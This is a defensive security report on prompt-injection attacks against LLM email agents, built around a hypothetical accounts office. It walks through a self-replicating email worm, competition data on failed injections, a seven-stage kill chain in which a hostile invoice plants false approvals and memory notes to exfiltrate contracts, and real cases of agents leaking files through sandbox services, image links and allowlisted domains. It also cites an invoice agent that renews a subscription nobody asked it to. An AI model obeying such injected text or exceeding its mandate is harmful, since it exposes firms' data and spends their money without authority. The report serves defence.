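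The worm's opening words strongly affected whether a search found it. When searches returned 70% of the mailbox, they found a version that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that opened with a friendly greeting. Persistence in stored mail is therefore a matter of chance, but an attacker can improve the odds by choosing the email's wording. An email that names one of the accounts office's regular suppliers is likely to come up whenever a clerk asks about that supplier.

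The worm also survived repeated copying. Once retrieved, it reproduced itself exactly and leaked data more than 90% of the time for roughly the first ten transfers. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the assistant read at once.

The models in these tests, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, are long out of date. The experiment treated every draft as sent, but a user who read the draft first might have noticed the copied text because it formed its own section. The user would not have that chance if the agent sent mail without review. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a later worm that needs no human action and spreads between different production agent frameworks through files the agents save.

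### Where attempts against an email assistant fail

These case studies describe attacks that worked. Data from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant, also show where attempts fail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each submission was an email meant to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every try. One successful email read like a colleague's impatient reminder and promised pizza and beer.

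Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, reanalysed the submissions.

| Outcome | Share of all submissions |
|---|---:|
| The assistant retrieved the email, but a defence detected it | 49.66% |
| The email passed the defence, but the assistant did not call the email tool | 46.80% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong content | 0.71% |
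| The assistant called the tool with the wrong address | 0.27% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.72% |

The remaining 1.84% never reached the assistant's context. Almost as many emails failed because the assistant ignored them as because a defence caught them.

Hashmi and colleagues also list the share of submissions that reached each stage in each phase, but those columns are not nested. For example, the 11.11% that called the tool in the first phase include emails that a defence had already flagged, so dividing one column by another would give a false rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues give nested counts for the first phase, where each row includes only submissions from the row above.

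| Step in the first phase | Submissions | Share of the previous step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participant submitted the email | 371,000 | |
| Assistant retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| No defence detected it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| The address was correct | 6,100 | 85% |
| The content was also correct | 3,000 | 49% |

Multiplying the shares gives the overall success rate of about 0.8%. Halving any one share would halve that rate if the others stayed the same, which is why it helps to defend at several stages.

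In practice the steps affect one another. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even with emails that a defence had detected. It called the tool for about 19% of the detected emails and 4% of the undetected ones. Wording forceful enough to steer the model also tends to be easier to detect, so an attacker who tones it down to get past a filter loses some control over the model. The defences blocked about 21,400 emails that would otherwise have achieved everything the attacker wanted, seven times as many as got through.

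The competition used Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would call the tool. The high retrieval rate also reflects the design, since in two of the four levels the hostile email was always in the context. The pattern most likely to carry over is that an attack has to get several details right after it has fooled the model. Hashmi and colleagues, who built a detector on this data, found the late steps easier to predict than the early ones.

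### One hostile invoice in the accounts office

Suppose a stranger poses as a new supplier and emails the accounts office a two-page invoice. The payment terms on the second page include a paragraph addressed to any software that processes the document. It claims that the firm's auditors have cleared the sender to receive supplier contracts and price lists. The table follows the invoice through all seven stages.

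| Stage | What the assistant does | What the firm could see | What kind of control could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | On Monday, it reads the invoice while filing the day's mail for a clerk | A first message from an unknown sender | A filter on incoming text |
| Privilege escalation | It accepts the claim about the auditors | Almost nothing, unless the log keeps the model's own text | Model training, and software that ignores claims of approval |
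| Reconnaissance | It searches the drive for contracts and price lists | Searches that filing an invoice does not require | An account that can open only the 600 files the assistant needs |
| Persistence | It saves a note that the sender is an approved audit contact | A new note, written just after it read outside mail | A clerk's approval for new notes |
| Command and control | On Wednesday, it reads a second email from the sender and, because of the note, treats the new request as routine | Another message from the same sender, followed by another odd search | A rule that notes cannot authorise anything |
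| Lateral movement | It forwards the invoice to the purchasing department, whose own agent reads it | An outsider's text in an internal message | A check for incoming text that reappears in outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | It emails the contracts and price lists to the sender | Attachments going to an address the firm has never dealt with before | Limits on recipients, or a clerk's approval before sending |

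Cohen and colleagues tested a check like the one shown for lateral movement. It caught every copy of their worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. An attack that rewords itself at each step would be harder to catch this way.

Few of the events in the third column would alarm anyone on their own, because new suppliers often write to the office and clerks do ask for old contracts. It is suspicious, though, when the assistant reads a stranger's first email and then searches for price lists during the same task. To detect this sequence, the firm needs a log that links each search, note and message to the task that produced it.

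The attacker doesn't need all seven stages. They could have used the paragraph in the invoice to request the price lists outright, and the assistant could have sent them on Monday. Blocking new notes would not have prevented that. One mitigation therefore breaks the chain only if it blocks a stage the attack needs. Only initial access and actions on objective appeared in all 36 cases. The accounts office can't reliably block initial access while its assistant reads mail from strangers, so the controls on sending matter most. The limit on files comes next, because it reduces what an attacker can steal by any route.

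Controls on the optional stages still help contain an attack and clean up after it. Suppose a clerk refuses to approve the outgoing email on Wednesday. The theft has failed, but the note is still in the assistant's memory, the invoice is on the drive and purchasing has a copy. If the firm follows Hutchins and colleagues' advice and works backwards from the blocked email, it will find all three. Otherwise, the attacker can try again on Thursday with much of the work already done.

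### Where the model fits badly

The most detailed criticism comes from Kodem, a security company that sells software for enforcing limits on agents. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026) agrees that injection is only the entry point, but objects to treating jailbreaking as privilege escalation. In its view, the boundary that matters is what the surrounding system lets the agent do. Many damaging attacks need no jailbreak, because the model works as designed and the system gives it too much access.

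EchoLeak supports this objection. Copilot was designed to retrieve relevant mail and use it in an answer, and it did so. In three of the cases with exactly four stages, including EchoLeak, the entry under privilege escalation describes something the product did automatically. Leaving those entries blank would reduce the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to 19. *SoK*, which presents the PIAtlas taxonomy of injection techniques, also separates injection from jailbreaking, because an injection that makes a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor breaks only the shop's own rules. Brodt and colleagues define jailbreaking more broadly to include breaking an application's instructions, and they accept that initial access may be enough when the attacker wants something the model would do anyway.

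The kill chain is least helpful with agent phishing. If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends the accounts office new bank details, the assistant may record them. The attack needs no jailbreak, search or hostile note. At most two of the seven stages apply, and initial access fits only loosely, because Brodt and colleagues define it as inserting malicious instructions and the email may contain only a false statement. The attacker does most of the work before sending the email, by reading old correspondence to learn the supplier's invoice numbers and writing style.

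The seven-stage chain leaves out that preparation. Kodem criticized the first version of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, dated January 14, 2026, for the same omission. That version had only five stages. The February 10 revision added reconnaissance and command and control, but its reconnaissance happens after entry. An accounts office should therefore also keep the first two phases of the 2011 model, and ask what an attacker could learn about the office from outside and whether they could rehearse on a copy of the assistant.

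Kodem also finds the comparison with malware imprecise. Promptware contains no program file, it may not take effect when the agent reads it again, and the harm depends on the agent's permissions. The comparison could lead a firm to buy something like a virus scanner, which looks for known bad text, even though a paraphrase of the attack may work just as well. Morris II is a partial counterexample, since it copied itself word for word. But although text in an agent's permanent memory is certain to reach the model, the model may not act on it, whereas a processor runs whatever program it loads.

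Another weakness of a kill chain is that it gives the order of events without describing the system in which they happen. An engineer can't tell from the label "persistence" whether the hostile text is in the mail server, the file store or the assistant's notes, or which component should have blocked it from being saved. Kodem argues that the first version of the paper focused on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data inside the model, with too little on the boundaries that engineers can build around it. The revised paper reviews defences for every stage except reconnaissance and says where in the system each defence belongs. A firm still needs its own map to connect a stage to a particular account or tool.

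Kodem also asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and what log evidence would correspond to each stage. Brodt and colleagues do not report testing this. In the revised paper, they say that attackers may skip or merge stages, that the boundaries are not always sharp, and that the chain is "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a fair defence of using the chain as a set of questions, but such flexibility makes the stage counts less meaningful as measurements. In the accounts office, two analysts might disagree about whether the false note belongs under persistence or command and control, but either label would lead them to ask who can write to the assistant's notes.

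## Limiting what the agent can read and do

An attacker who takes over the accounts assistant can use only the assistant's permissions, so the firm should narrow them in ordinary software, such as the mail server or the file store. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model, and checking whether the software blocks it.

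### Permissions, starting with the account

The first step is to give the assistant its own account, which restricts nothing by itself but is needed to apply every other limit. The assistant now uses the shared inbox's account and has the finance group's access to files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving an agent an identity distinct from any employee's and recording who requested each action, which agent carried it out and for which task. The firm could then tell the assistant's emails from the clerks' and suspend the assistant without locking anyone else out.

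The firm can then remove the account from the finance group and give it access only to the folders that hold the 600 files it needs. The assistant can still file new invoices, because it reads each one as an email attachment and can save it to a folder where it may add files but not open or replace existing ones. This limit is needed even if a clerk must approve what the assistant sends. As OpenAI points out, the assistant may already have read sensitive records by then, and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

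Reading, drafting, sending and deleting mail should be four separate permissions. The accounts assistant needs to read the shared inbox, and it can draft a message to anyone, because a draft isn't delivered until a clerk sends it. It should send only to addresses on the supplier list and delete nothing. If the mail system can't permit drafting without also permitting sending, a small program between the agent and the mail server can enforce the separation. That program has to check every field that can hold an address. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that looked at fields with names such as "to" and "recipient", while the email tool in the test used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

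The drive needs the same kind of limit. The file-saving tool can currently edit the supplier list, so a hostile email could get around the limit on recipients by having the assistant add the attacker's address to the list and then write to it. The firm should move the list out of the assistant's reach and give the assistant a tool that only proposes changes for a clerk to make.

A cap on amounts does not replace these distinctions. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

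Credentials should expire quickly and stay outside the model's context. In OpenAI's arrangement, a request creates a task token that records who made the request and for what purpose. The software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each good for one service and one kind of action. If a clerk asks the assistant at 9 a.m. to file the morning's invoices, the credentials might cover reading the inbox and adding files until 10. An attacker whose email arrives at noon has no working credentials to exploit, unless another task is running.

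An attacker can steal a credential that is hidden from the model if the agent still writes the network request. Sophos warns that a compromised agent can address the request to the attacker's server, and the software will attach the credential and send it. A sealed tool prevents this by fixing the address and letting the agent fill in only a few parameters, such as an invoice number, but someone has to define a tool for every service the agent uses. In May 2026 Sophos could find no single project that provided the whole arrangement.

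Limits on memory keep a successful attack from outlasting the session. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent then cited it to refuse harmless requests in later sessions. Sophos recommends logging every write to memory as a security event.

The accounts office can go further, because its assistant's notes are simple. Each note could consist of a supplier's name and one option from a fixed list, such as "sends credit notes separately", with no option that means "skip the checks". The software could also hold any note that the assistant writes after reading outside mail until a clerk accepts it. If the software records which email the assistant read before writing each note, the firm can find and delete all the notes from one attack.

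### Privileges that depend on whose text the agent reads

These permissions still let the assistant open all 600 files while it reads a stranger's email. David C endorses a rule that narrows the permissions for each message by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

In the accounts office, anyone may submit an invoice and receive an answer, so the assistant keeps those abilities while it reads a stranger's email. While it reads a known supplier's email, it also keeps access to that supplier's records. If two suppliers' emails are in the same context, the assistant keeps only the permissions that both suppliers have. Neither supplier may see the other's records, so the assistant loses access to both sets. To avoid this, it has to handle each message in a fresh session. The software must also track who wrote each text, including saved invoices and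 emails that a clerk forwards.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is coarser and easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as deleting files.

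Meta describes three ways to limit an email assistant. If it can access private data and send mail freely, it reads mail only from trusted senders. If it can read any mail and send freely, it has no access to private data. If it can read any mail and access private data, it sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also switch between these limits during a session. For example, it could search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

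The table applies both rules to the accounts assistant's work.

| Task | Privileges drop to the writer's | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| File an attached invoice | Survives, with a folder that only accepts new files | Survives in a session without private files |
| Ask the sender for a missing order number | Survives | Survives in a session without private files |
| Send a supplier its own remittance slip | Survives for a known supplier | Survives if the supplier counts as a trusted recipient, or with a clerk's approval |
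| Change a supplier's bank details | A clerk makes the change | A clerk approves the change |
| Summarize the day's mail for a clerk | Survives, one message at a time | Survives in a session that cannot send or change anything |
| Compare prices from several suppliers' files | Fails | Survives in a session that cannot send or change anything |
| Report on payments from the firm's own ledger | Survives | Survives, since no outsider wrote the text |

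The assistant can still do most of the routine work, but a clerk can no longer tell it to deal with the morning's messages in one session with every tool available. The rules differ on price comparisons. The Rule of Two allows the assistant to read all the price lists as long as nothing leaves the session. The privilege-drop rule forbids this, because no supplier may see another's prices. The stricter rule has some merit even when nothing leaves the session, since a supplier could hide text in its price list that makes the assistant report its offer as the cheapest. Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

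Neither rule helps when the firm trusts the wrong party. For example, if an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, it remains a trusted recipient with all of that supplier's privileges.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Splitting work into sessions is awkward when one task needs both a stranger's text and a powerful tool. In a two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, the task can use both, but the model that reads outside text cannot act. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the parts. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to send a supplier called Northgate the remittance slip it wants:

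1. The request goes to a privileged model, which can call tools but never sees outside text.
2. The privileged model asks for Northgate's latest email. Ordinary software called the orchestrator fetches the email and stores it under the name EMAIL, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the invoice number in EMAIL. The orchestrator stores the answer as INVOICE.
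4. The privileged model calls the search tool with INVOICE and the mail tool with the slip that the search returns. The orchestrator fills in the real values when each tool runs.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send out price lists, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The instruction can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can influence those notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

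Developers can reduce this risk by restricting the answers a model can give. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices by giving each file to a separate quarantined model, which can answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can at most get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real one.

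A simpler defense is to fix the agent's plan in advance. Before reading any outside text, the model lists the tool calls it will make, and the software refuses all others. If the user asks the agent to send the day's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. Hostile text may also influence details the plan left open, such as a mail assistant's search terms, and so bring extra private information into a reply.

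If the plan has branches, an attacker may be able to choose between them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. For example, an accounts office's plan might have the assistant file an invoice directly if it matches a purchase order and otherwise pass it to a clerk. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to output a match bypasses the clerk, even though the assistant still follows its approved plan.

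### Checking where each value came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines two models with a fixed plan and adds a check on the values passed to tools. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter then runs the program, calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract information from text, and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter compares these records with a policy. If they do not satisfy it, the interpreter blocks the call or refers it to the user.

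Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the logic behind CaMeL and FIDES, a related system. Every value has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. Anything that the agent derives from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value, and if a value z combines x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

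readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When outside text has influenced the decision to send, the message d may go to the recipients R without approval only if all of them may read it:

R ⊆ readers(d)

Suppose the clerks and Northgate may read one contract, and the clerks and another supplier, Southfield, may read a second. Only the clerks may read a text that draws on both, so the software stops the assistant from sending it to either supplier. The check also blocks the swapped address in Willison's example, because the attacker is not allowed to read the document.

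Information-flow control can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user, Alex, asks an agent to answer his unanswered mail. The mail includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read what it writes, so it cannot send Marco a reply without asking Alex.

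*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which blocks emails to outside addresses if they draw on sensitive data and were influenced by untrusted text. In a small test, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, all five attacks failed, and the agent still completed its harmless task every time.

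Labels record where a value came from, but not whether it is true. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, which lets whoever wrote the file choose the payee and the amount. The agent cannot pay the bill if the policy rejects account numbers from untrusted files, but it will pay a false bill if the policy accepts them. No architecture can determine which account number is genuine, and accounts offices routinely handle this kind of task.

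*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL assumes the user's prompt can be trusted, so a clerk who pastes a stranger's text into a request could let the stranger influence the plan. CaMeL also doesn't address side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the timing of requests. Saved data needs labels too, and *SPA* (2026) applies labels and a fixed plan to agents that keep data between requests.

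### The cost in completed tasks

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 simulated tasks, such as banking and office work.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
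| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

Other teams found much the same. In *SecureClaw* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

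These figures probably overstate how much usefulness the agent loses. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* both present rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark. Hempel and colleagues also ran every defence without a person present, so a blocked action stayed blocked even if a user would have approved it.

Kolluri and colleagues object to this comparison. Undefended agents score well on these benchmarks because nobody has to approve their actions, whereas real products often ask for approval before any consequential step. They therefore counted only the tasks that an agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks. FIDES, which asks only when a label check fails, finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version that plans around the policy, finished 59.1%. A firm that already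 requires approvals might get more work done with labels than without them.

Simpler designs can reduce task completion even more. One AgentDojo defence has the model choose the tools it needs at the start and disables the rest. *The Same Zero* reports that none of 576 attacks on banking tasks succeeded against this defence, but the agent completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded only 4.3% of the time, so the defence prevented the agent from completing many tasks in order to remove a fairly small risk.

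Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a fixed plan to limit an email assistant only slightly, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on a stranger's text. That holds for narrow requests but not for open-ended ones, where the right steps become clear only as the agent reads. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests agents on open-ended tasks, an undefended agent completed 53.3% of the tasks. An agent restricted by Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy that a model derives from the request, completed 6.7%. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this test because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

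An accounts office should do better than these averages because most of its work consists of a few procedures, such as filing an invoice or asking for an order number, and a developer could write and test a plan for each one in advance. Clerks can help by making precise requests. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request named the action and every detail, 63.9% when the agent had to read some details from outside text, and 87.5% when that text also determined the action.

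Some newer systems give up a little security to complete more tasks. Kairos uses a policy for clear cases, holds uncertain actions while the agent carries on, and uses a second model to decide whether to release them. With GPT-4.1, it completed 85.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded. When it refused every uncertain action instead, it completed only 42.7% of tasks. Much of its usefulness therefore depends on the second model, which reads untrusted text and which an attacker can also try to deceive. In a test, 8.8% of attacks adapted to the defence succeeded, mainly on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

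### Use in products

Sophos wrote in May 2026 that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI as examples. It also said no production-grade version of CaMeL existed.

Microsoft has made parts of the approach available to developers. Its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a security module that supports two models and label checks. If the customer turns the feature on, GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can label what it returns as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for the approach, but the user must turn it on and it does not yet cover every tool.

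Microsoft still calls this work a set of prototypes, and its availability to developers does not show how many use it. Both accounts date from around the middle of 2026, so a firm buying an assistant at the end of the year should ask the vendor whether the model that reads mail can also call tools, and what checks each call before it runs. If the vendor has no such design, the firm can still apply every limit on accounts, files, recipients and notes.

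### The accounts office after the limits

Suppose the firm has 120 suppliers. Of the 600 files the assistant needs, 480 each concern one supplier, an average of four files per supplier, and the other 120 are internal. The table shows how many files an attacker could obtain by email as the firm adds each limit.

| Limits in force | Stranger | Someone in a supplier's mailbox |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40,000 | 40,000 |
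| The assistant can open only 600 files | 600 | 600 |
| It can also send only to known suppliers | 0 | 600 |
| While it reads a supplier's email, it can also open only that supplier's files | 0 | 4 |

The limit on files removes 98.5% of what either attacker could steal. The limit on recipients then stops the stranger, if the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a web request, but it doesn't stop a hijacked supplier. If each supplier's mailbox has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, the chance that at least one of the 120 is hijacked that year is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. The firm should therefore expect an attacker to be on its list of permitted recipients eventually, so the protection in the last row is worth the effort of sorting files by supplier.

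The limits also create work. If 15 people who are not on the list need an answer each day, and a clerk takes two minutes to check and send each draft, the clerk spends half an hour a day on this.

An attacker can still do harm without stealing files. Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can ask for a change of bank details, and the assistant will pass the request to a clerk, who may approve it after checking only the sender's address. An invoice can also contain an inflated amount in a field the assistant is supposed to copy.

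A stranger can try to make the assistant leave something out of a summary or describe a suspicious invoice as routine. If the assistant may write to any known supplier, a hostile email could make it tell all 120 suppliers to send their statements to a new address, and the message would come from an account they trust. The firm can prevent this by letting the assistant reply only to the sender of the message it is handling and keeping all other outgoing mail as drafts.

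## Filtering what the agent sends and requests

Even with narrow permissions, the accounts assistant has to send messages, because answering suppliers is part of its job. Agent traffic is everything that passes from an agent to another system or person, including web requests, outgoing email, links that share a file, calls to internal services such as the file store, and messages to other agents. If a firm filters only web requests, an attacker can still use the other routes.

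### What a receiver should check

If the firm assumes its agent is compromised, any system that receives the agent's traffic has to treat it as something an attacker may have written. Valenzuela recommends validating every call as if it came from an unknown user, no matter how many earlier calls were harmless. Suppose the assistant opens a Northgate contract at 10:00 and asks for it again at 10:10. It may have read a hostile email in between, so the file store should check again whether the current task covers Northgate's files.

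Receivers also need rate limits designed for agents. Attribit's *Treat Your AI Agents Like You Treat Untrusted Code* recommends keeping agents' traffic on a separate path from people's because the two need different limits. If the assistant normally opens about 100 files in an eight-hour day, it would rarely reach a limit of 20 an hour. With that limit, an attacker would need 30 hours to open all 600 files.

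The rule against trusting the model's claims of approval also applies between agents. If the assistant tells the purchasing department's agent that a director wants a contract released today, the department's software should check for the director's approval in a record that neither agent can write to.

### The route out of the network

The first network control is an isolated segment, a part of the network whose firewall blocks all outgoing connections except those to the outbound proxy. The proxy is a server that receives all the agent's network requests and can block them. Attribit points out that without the segment the proxy is only advisory, since a compromised agent might connect to the internet directly.

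Many programs find their proxy through a setting on the machine, which hostile code can ignore. Pluto Security found a stricter arrangement in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The service sets the proxy's address in ten places, to cover every kind of program, and also controls the network from outside the agent's container. The container has no DNS server configured, which closes an easily missed way to leak data, because looking up a name such as "secret-text.attacker.example" can deliver the secret to whoever runs the attacker's name server.

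The segment must also cover any service that fetches data for the agent. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, ran in a sandbox meant to block network access. A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and it accepted any web address as a file's location. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, researchers used that service to fetch commands from their own server and send back the results in the web addresses of later requests. The user's stop button did not end the attack because background processes kept running. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by August 19, 2026, eight weeks after the researchers reported it.

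Once all requests go through the proxy, the firm can have it refuse any destination that isn't on an approved list. But many reputable sites accept material from anyone. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* (2026) gives the example of docs.google.com, which a firm might allow so that its agent can read shared documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, so an attacker can create a form and have the agent submit stolen data to it. Wildcards are worse, because an entry for every address ending in amazonaws.com covers any storage an attacker rents from Amazon as well as the firm's own.

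Such gaps are easy for attackers to find. Willison describes an injection that made Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, send the contents of dozens of private emails to a Google Form. The attack used a rule that let Superhuman load images from docs.google.com. Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone record the requests sent to it, in its default list of allowed domains.

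The last network control is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach and have the proxy add them after a request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic notes that an attacker then cannot steal them from the sandbox, because they were never there. Its agent for the chat service Slack runs each conversation in a separate sandbox with no stored credentials. A proxy adds the right credential to each outgoing request and blocks requests that no rule allows. A firm using this control should tie each credential to one destination, so that the proxy never attaches the file store's key to a request addressed elsewhere.

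The proxy also has to reject credentials that an attacker supplies. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could reach only approved domains, including Anthropic's. PromptArmor hid an attacker's Anthropic key in a file and had the agent use it to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on that approved domain. According to wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude*, Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to the agent's machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes like this one led the company to revise its designs.

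A proxy must decrypt the traffic to make that check, because an encrypted request shows little more than the site's name. The proxy can then read every message and credential that passes through it. The firm should therefore list it among the components that must be trustworthy, and keep it out of the agent's control.

### Email needs its own rules

A network filter can't easily distinguish a message to Northgate from a message to a thief, because both go to the firm's own mail server. The server, or a small program in front of it, therefore has to inspect the messages.

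A list of allowed recipients should contain exact addresses. If one supplier uses a Gmail address and the firm allows all of gmail.com, anyone can open an account there and receive the assistant's mail. The assistant also should not be able to create forwarding rules, because a single rule would keep sending out copies of new mail after the attack ended.

Attachment rules work best when they depend on where a file came from. A rule that blocks file names containing "contract" fails as soon as the assistant saves a copy under another name. A rule that permits only remittance slips generated by the payment system for the email's recipient is harder to get around. The software should refuse encrypted archives, which it cannot inspect, and treat links to files as attachments. The assistant could still copy the text of a contract into the body of an email, so the body needs a rule too.

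Delayed sending holds each message for a while so that someone can cancel it. With a 30-minute delay, a clerk who notices an attack within half an hour of its start can still cancel every message. The delay is useless if nobody is watching, as when an automation runs at night, so only office hours should count toward the delay.

Images in email can leak data even when the message never leaves the firm. Copilot Cowork asks for approval before sending most email, but it made an exception for messages to the user's own inbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that used this exception. The attack's instructions were hidden in a skill, a file the agent reads to learn a task. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links that open files without a login and put them in the addresses of images in a message to the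 user. When the user opened the message, the mail or chat program requested the images and thereby sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

Chat programs can leak data in a similar way when they fetch link previews. PromptArmor notes that fetching a preview sends the same kind of request as clicking the link, so the data leaves as soon as the agent's answer appears. The accounts office can prevent both leaks by converting everything the assistant writes to plain text and turning off remote images and previews in the clerks' programs.

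### CrabTrap and the model as judge

An accounts assistant needs to reach few destinations, but an agent with more varied work may need hundreds, and fixed lists become hard to maintain. Brex, a corporate card and expense software company, built an outbound proxy for this situation and released it as open source in April 2026. *CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) explains that the proxy first checks a request's address and method against fixed rules, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides one that allows it. If no rule matches, a language model reads the request alongside a policy written in ordinary language and answers "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

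Brex found that its agents soon settle into regular patterns, which staff can turn into fixed rules. In one production use, the model judged fewer than 3% of requests, so it added little delay. CrabTrap can also draft a policy from an agent's past traffic and replay old requests to show what a change would block. After a few days of real traffic, the drafts agreed with human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests held back for testing. Franceschi gives no exact figure, and agreement on everyday traffic does not show how the judge handles an attacker. A policy drafted from observed traffic could also permit an attack that was already under way.

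On the forum Hacker News, several commenters objected that the judge is also a language model, so its decisions are probabilistic and an attacker can try to fool it. One added that a judge from the same model family as the agent may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Another said that anyone who can influence the request can also influence the judge's input. CrabTrap encodes each request as structured data to keep the judge from treating the request's contents as instructions, but a commenter replied that such structure does not reliably prevent this. Others defended the judge as one layer among several, since fixed rules can't anticipate every case.

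The size of the problem depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose the judge wrongly allows 1% of hostile requests and its errors are independent. An agent that makes 100 slightly different attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. If the software stops the task after three refusals, the chance falls to about 3%. A firm that uses a judge should therefore count refusals as well as requests.

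The effect of a judge on risk also depends on what the firm would otherwise do with unmatched requests. If it would let them through, even a fallible judge reduces the risk. If it would refuse them, a judge can only add risk, in exchange for more completed work. The accounts office would refuse them and doesn't need a judge. Brex's agents do more varied work, and Franceschi argues that the alternatives were too restrictive or took too much effort to extend.

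The judge model examined only 3% of requests. If a fixed rule allows docs.google.com, CrabTrap forwards a submission to an attacker's form on that domain without consulting the model. A firm could instead have the model review requests that the rules already allow, with the power only to refuse them. The model's mistakes could then block legitimate work but could not let through a request that the rules would refuse.

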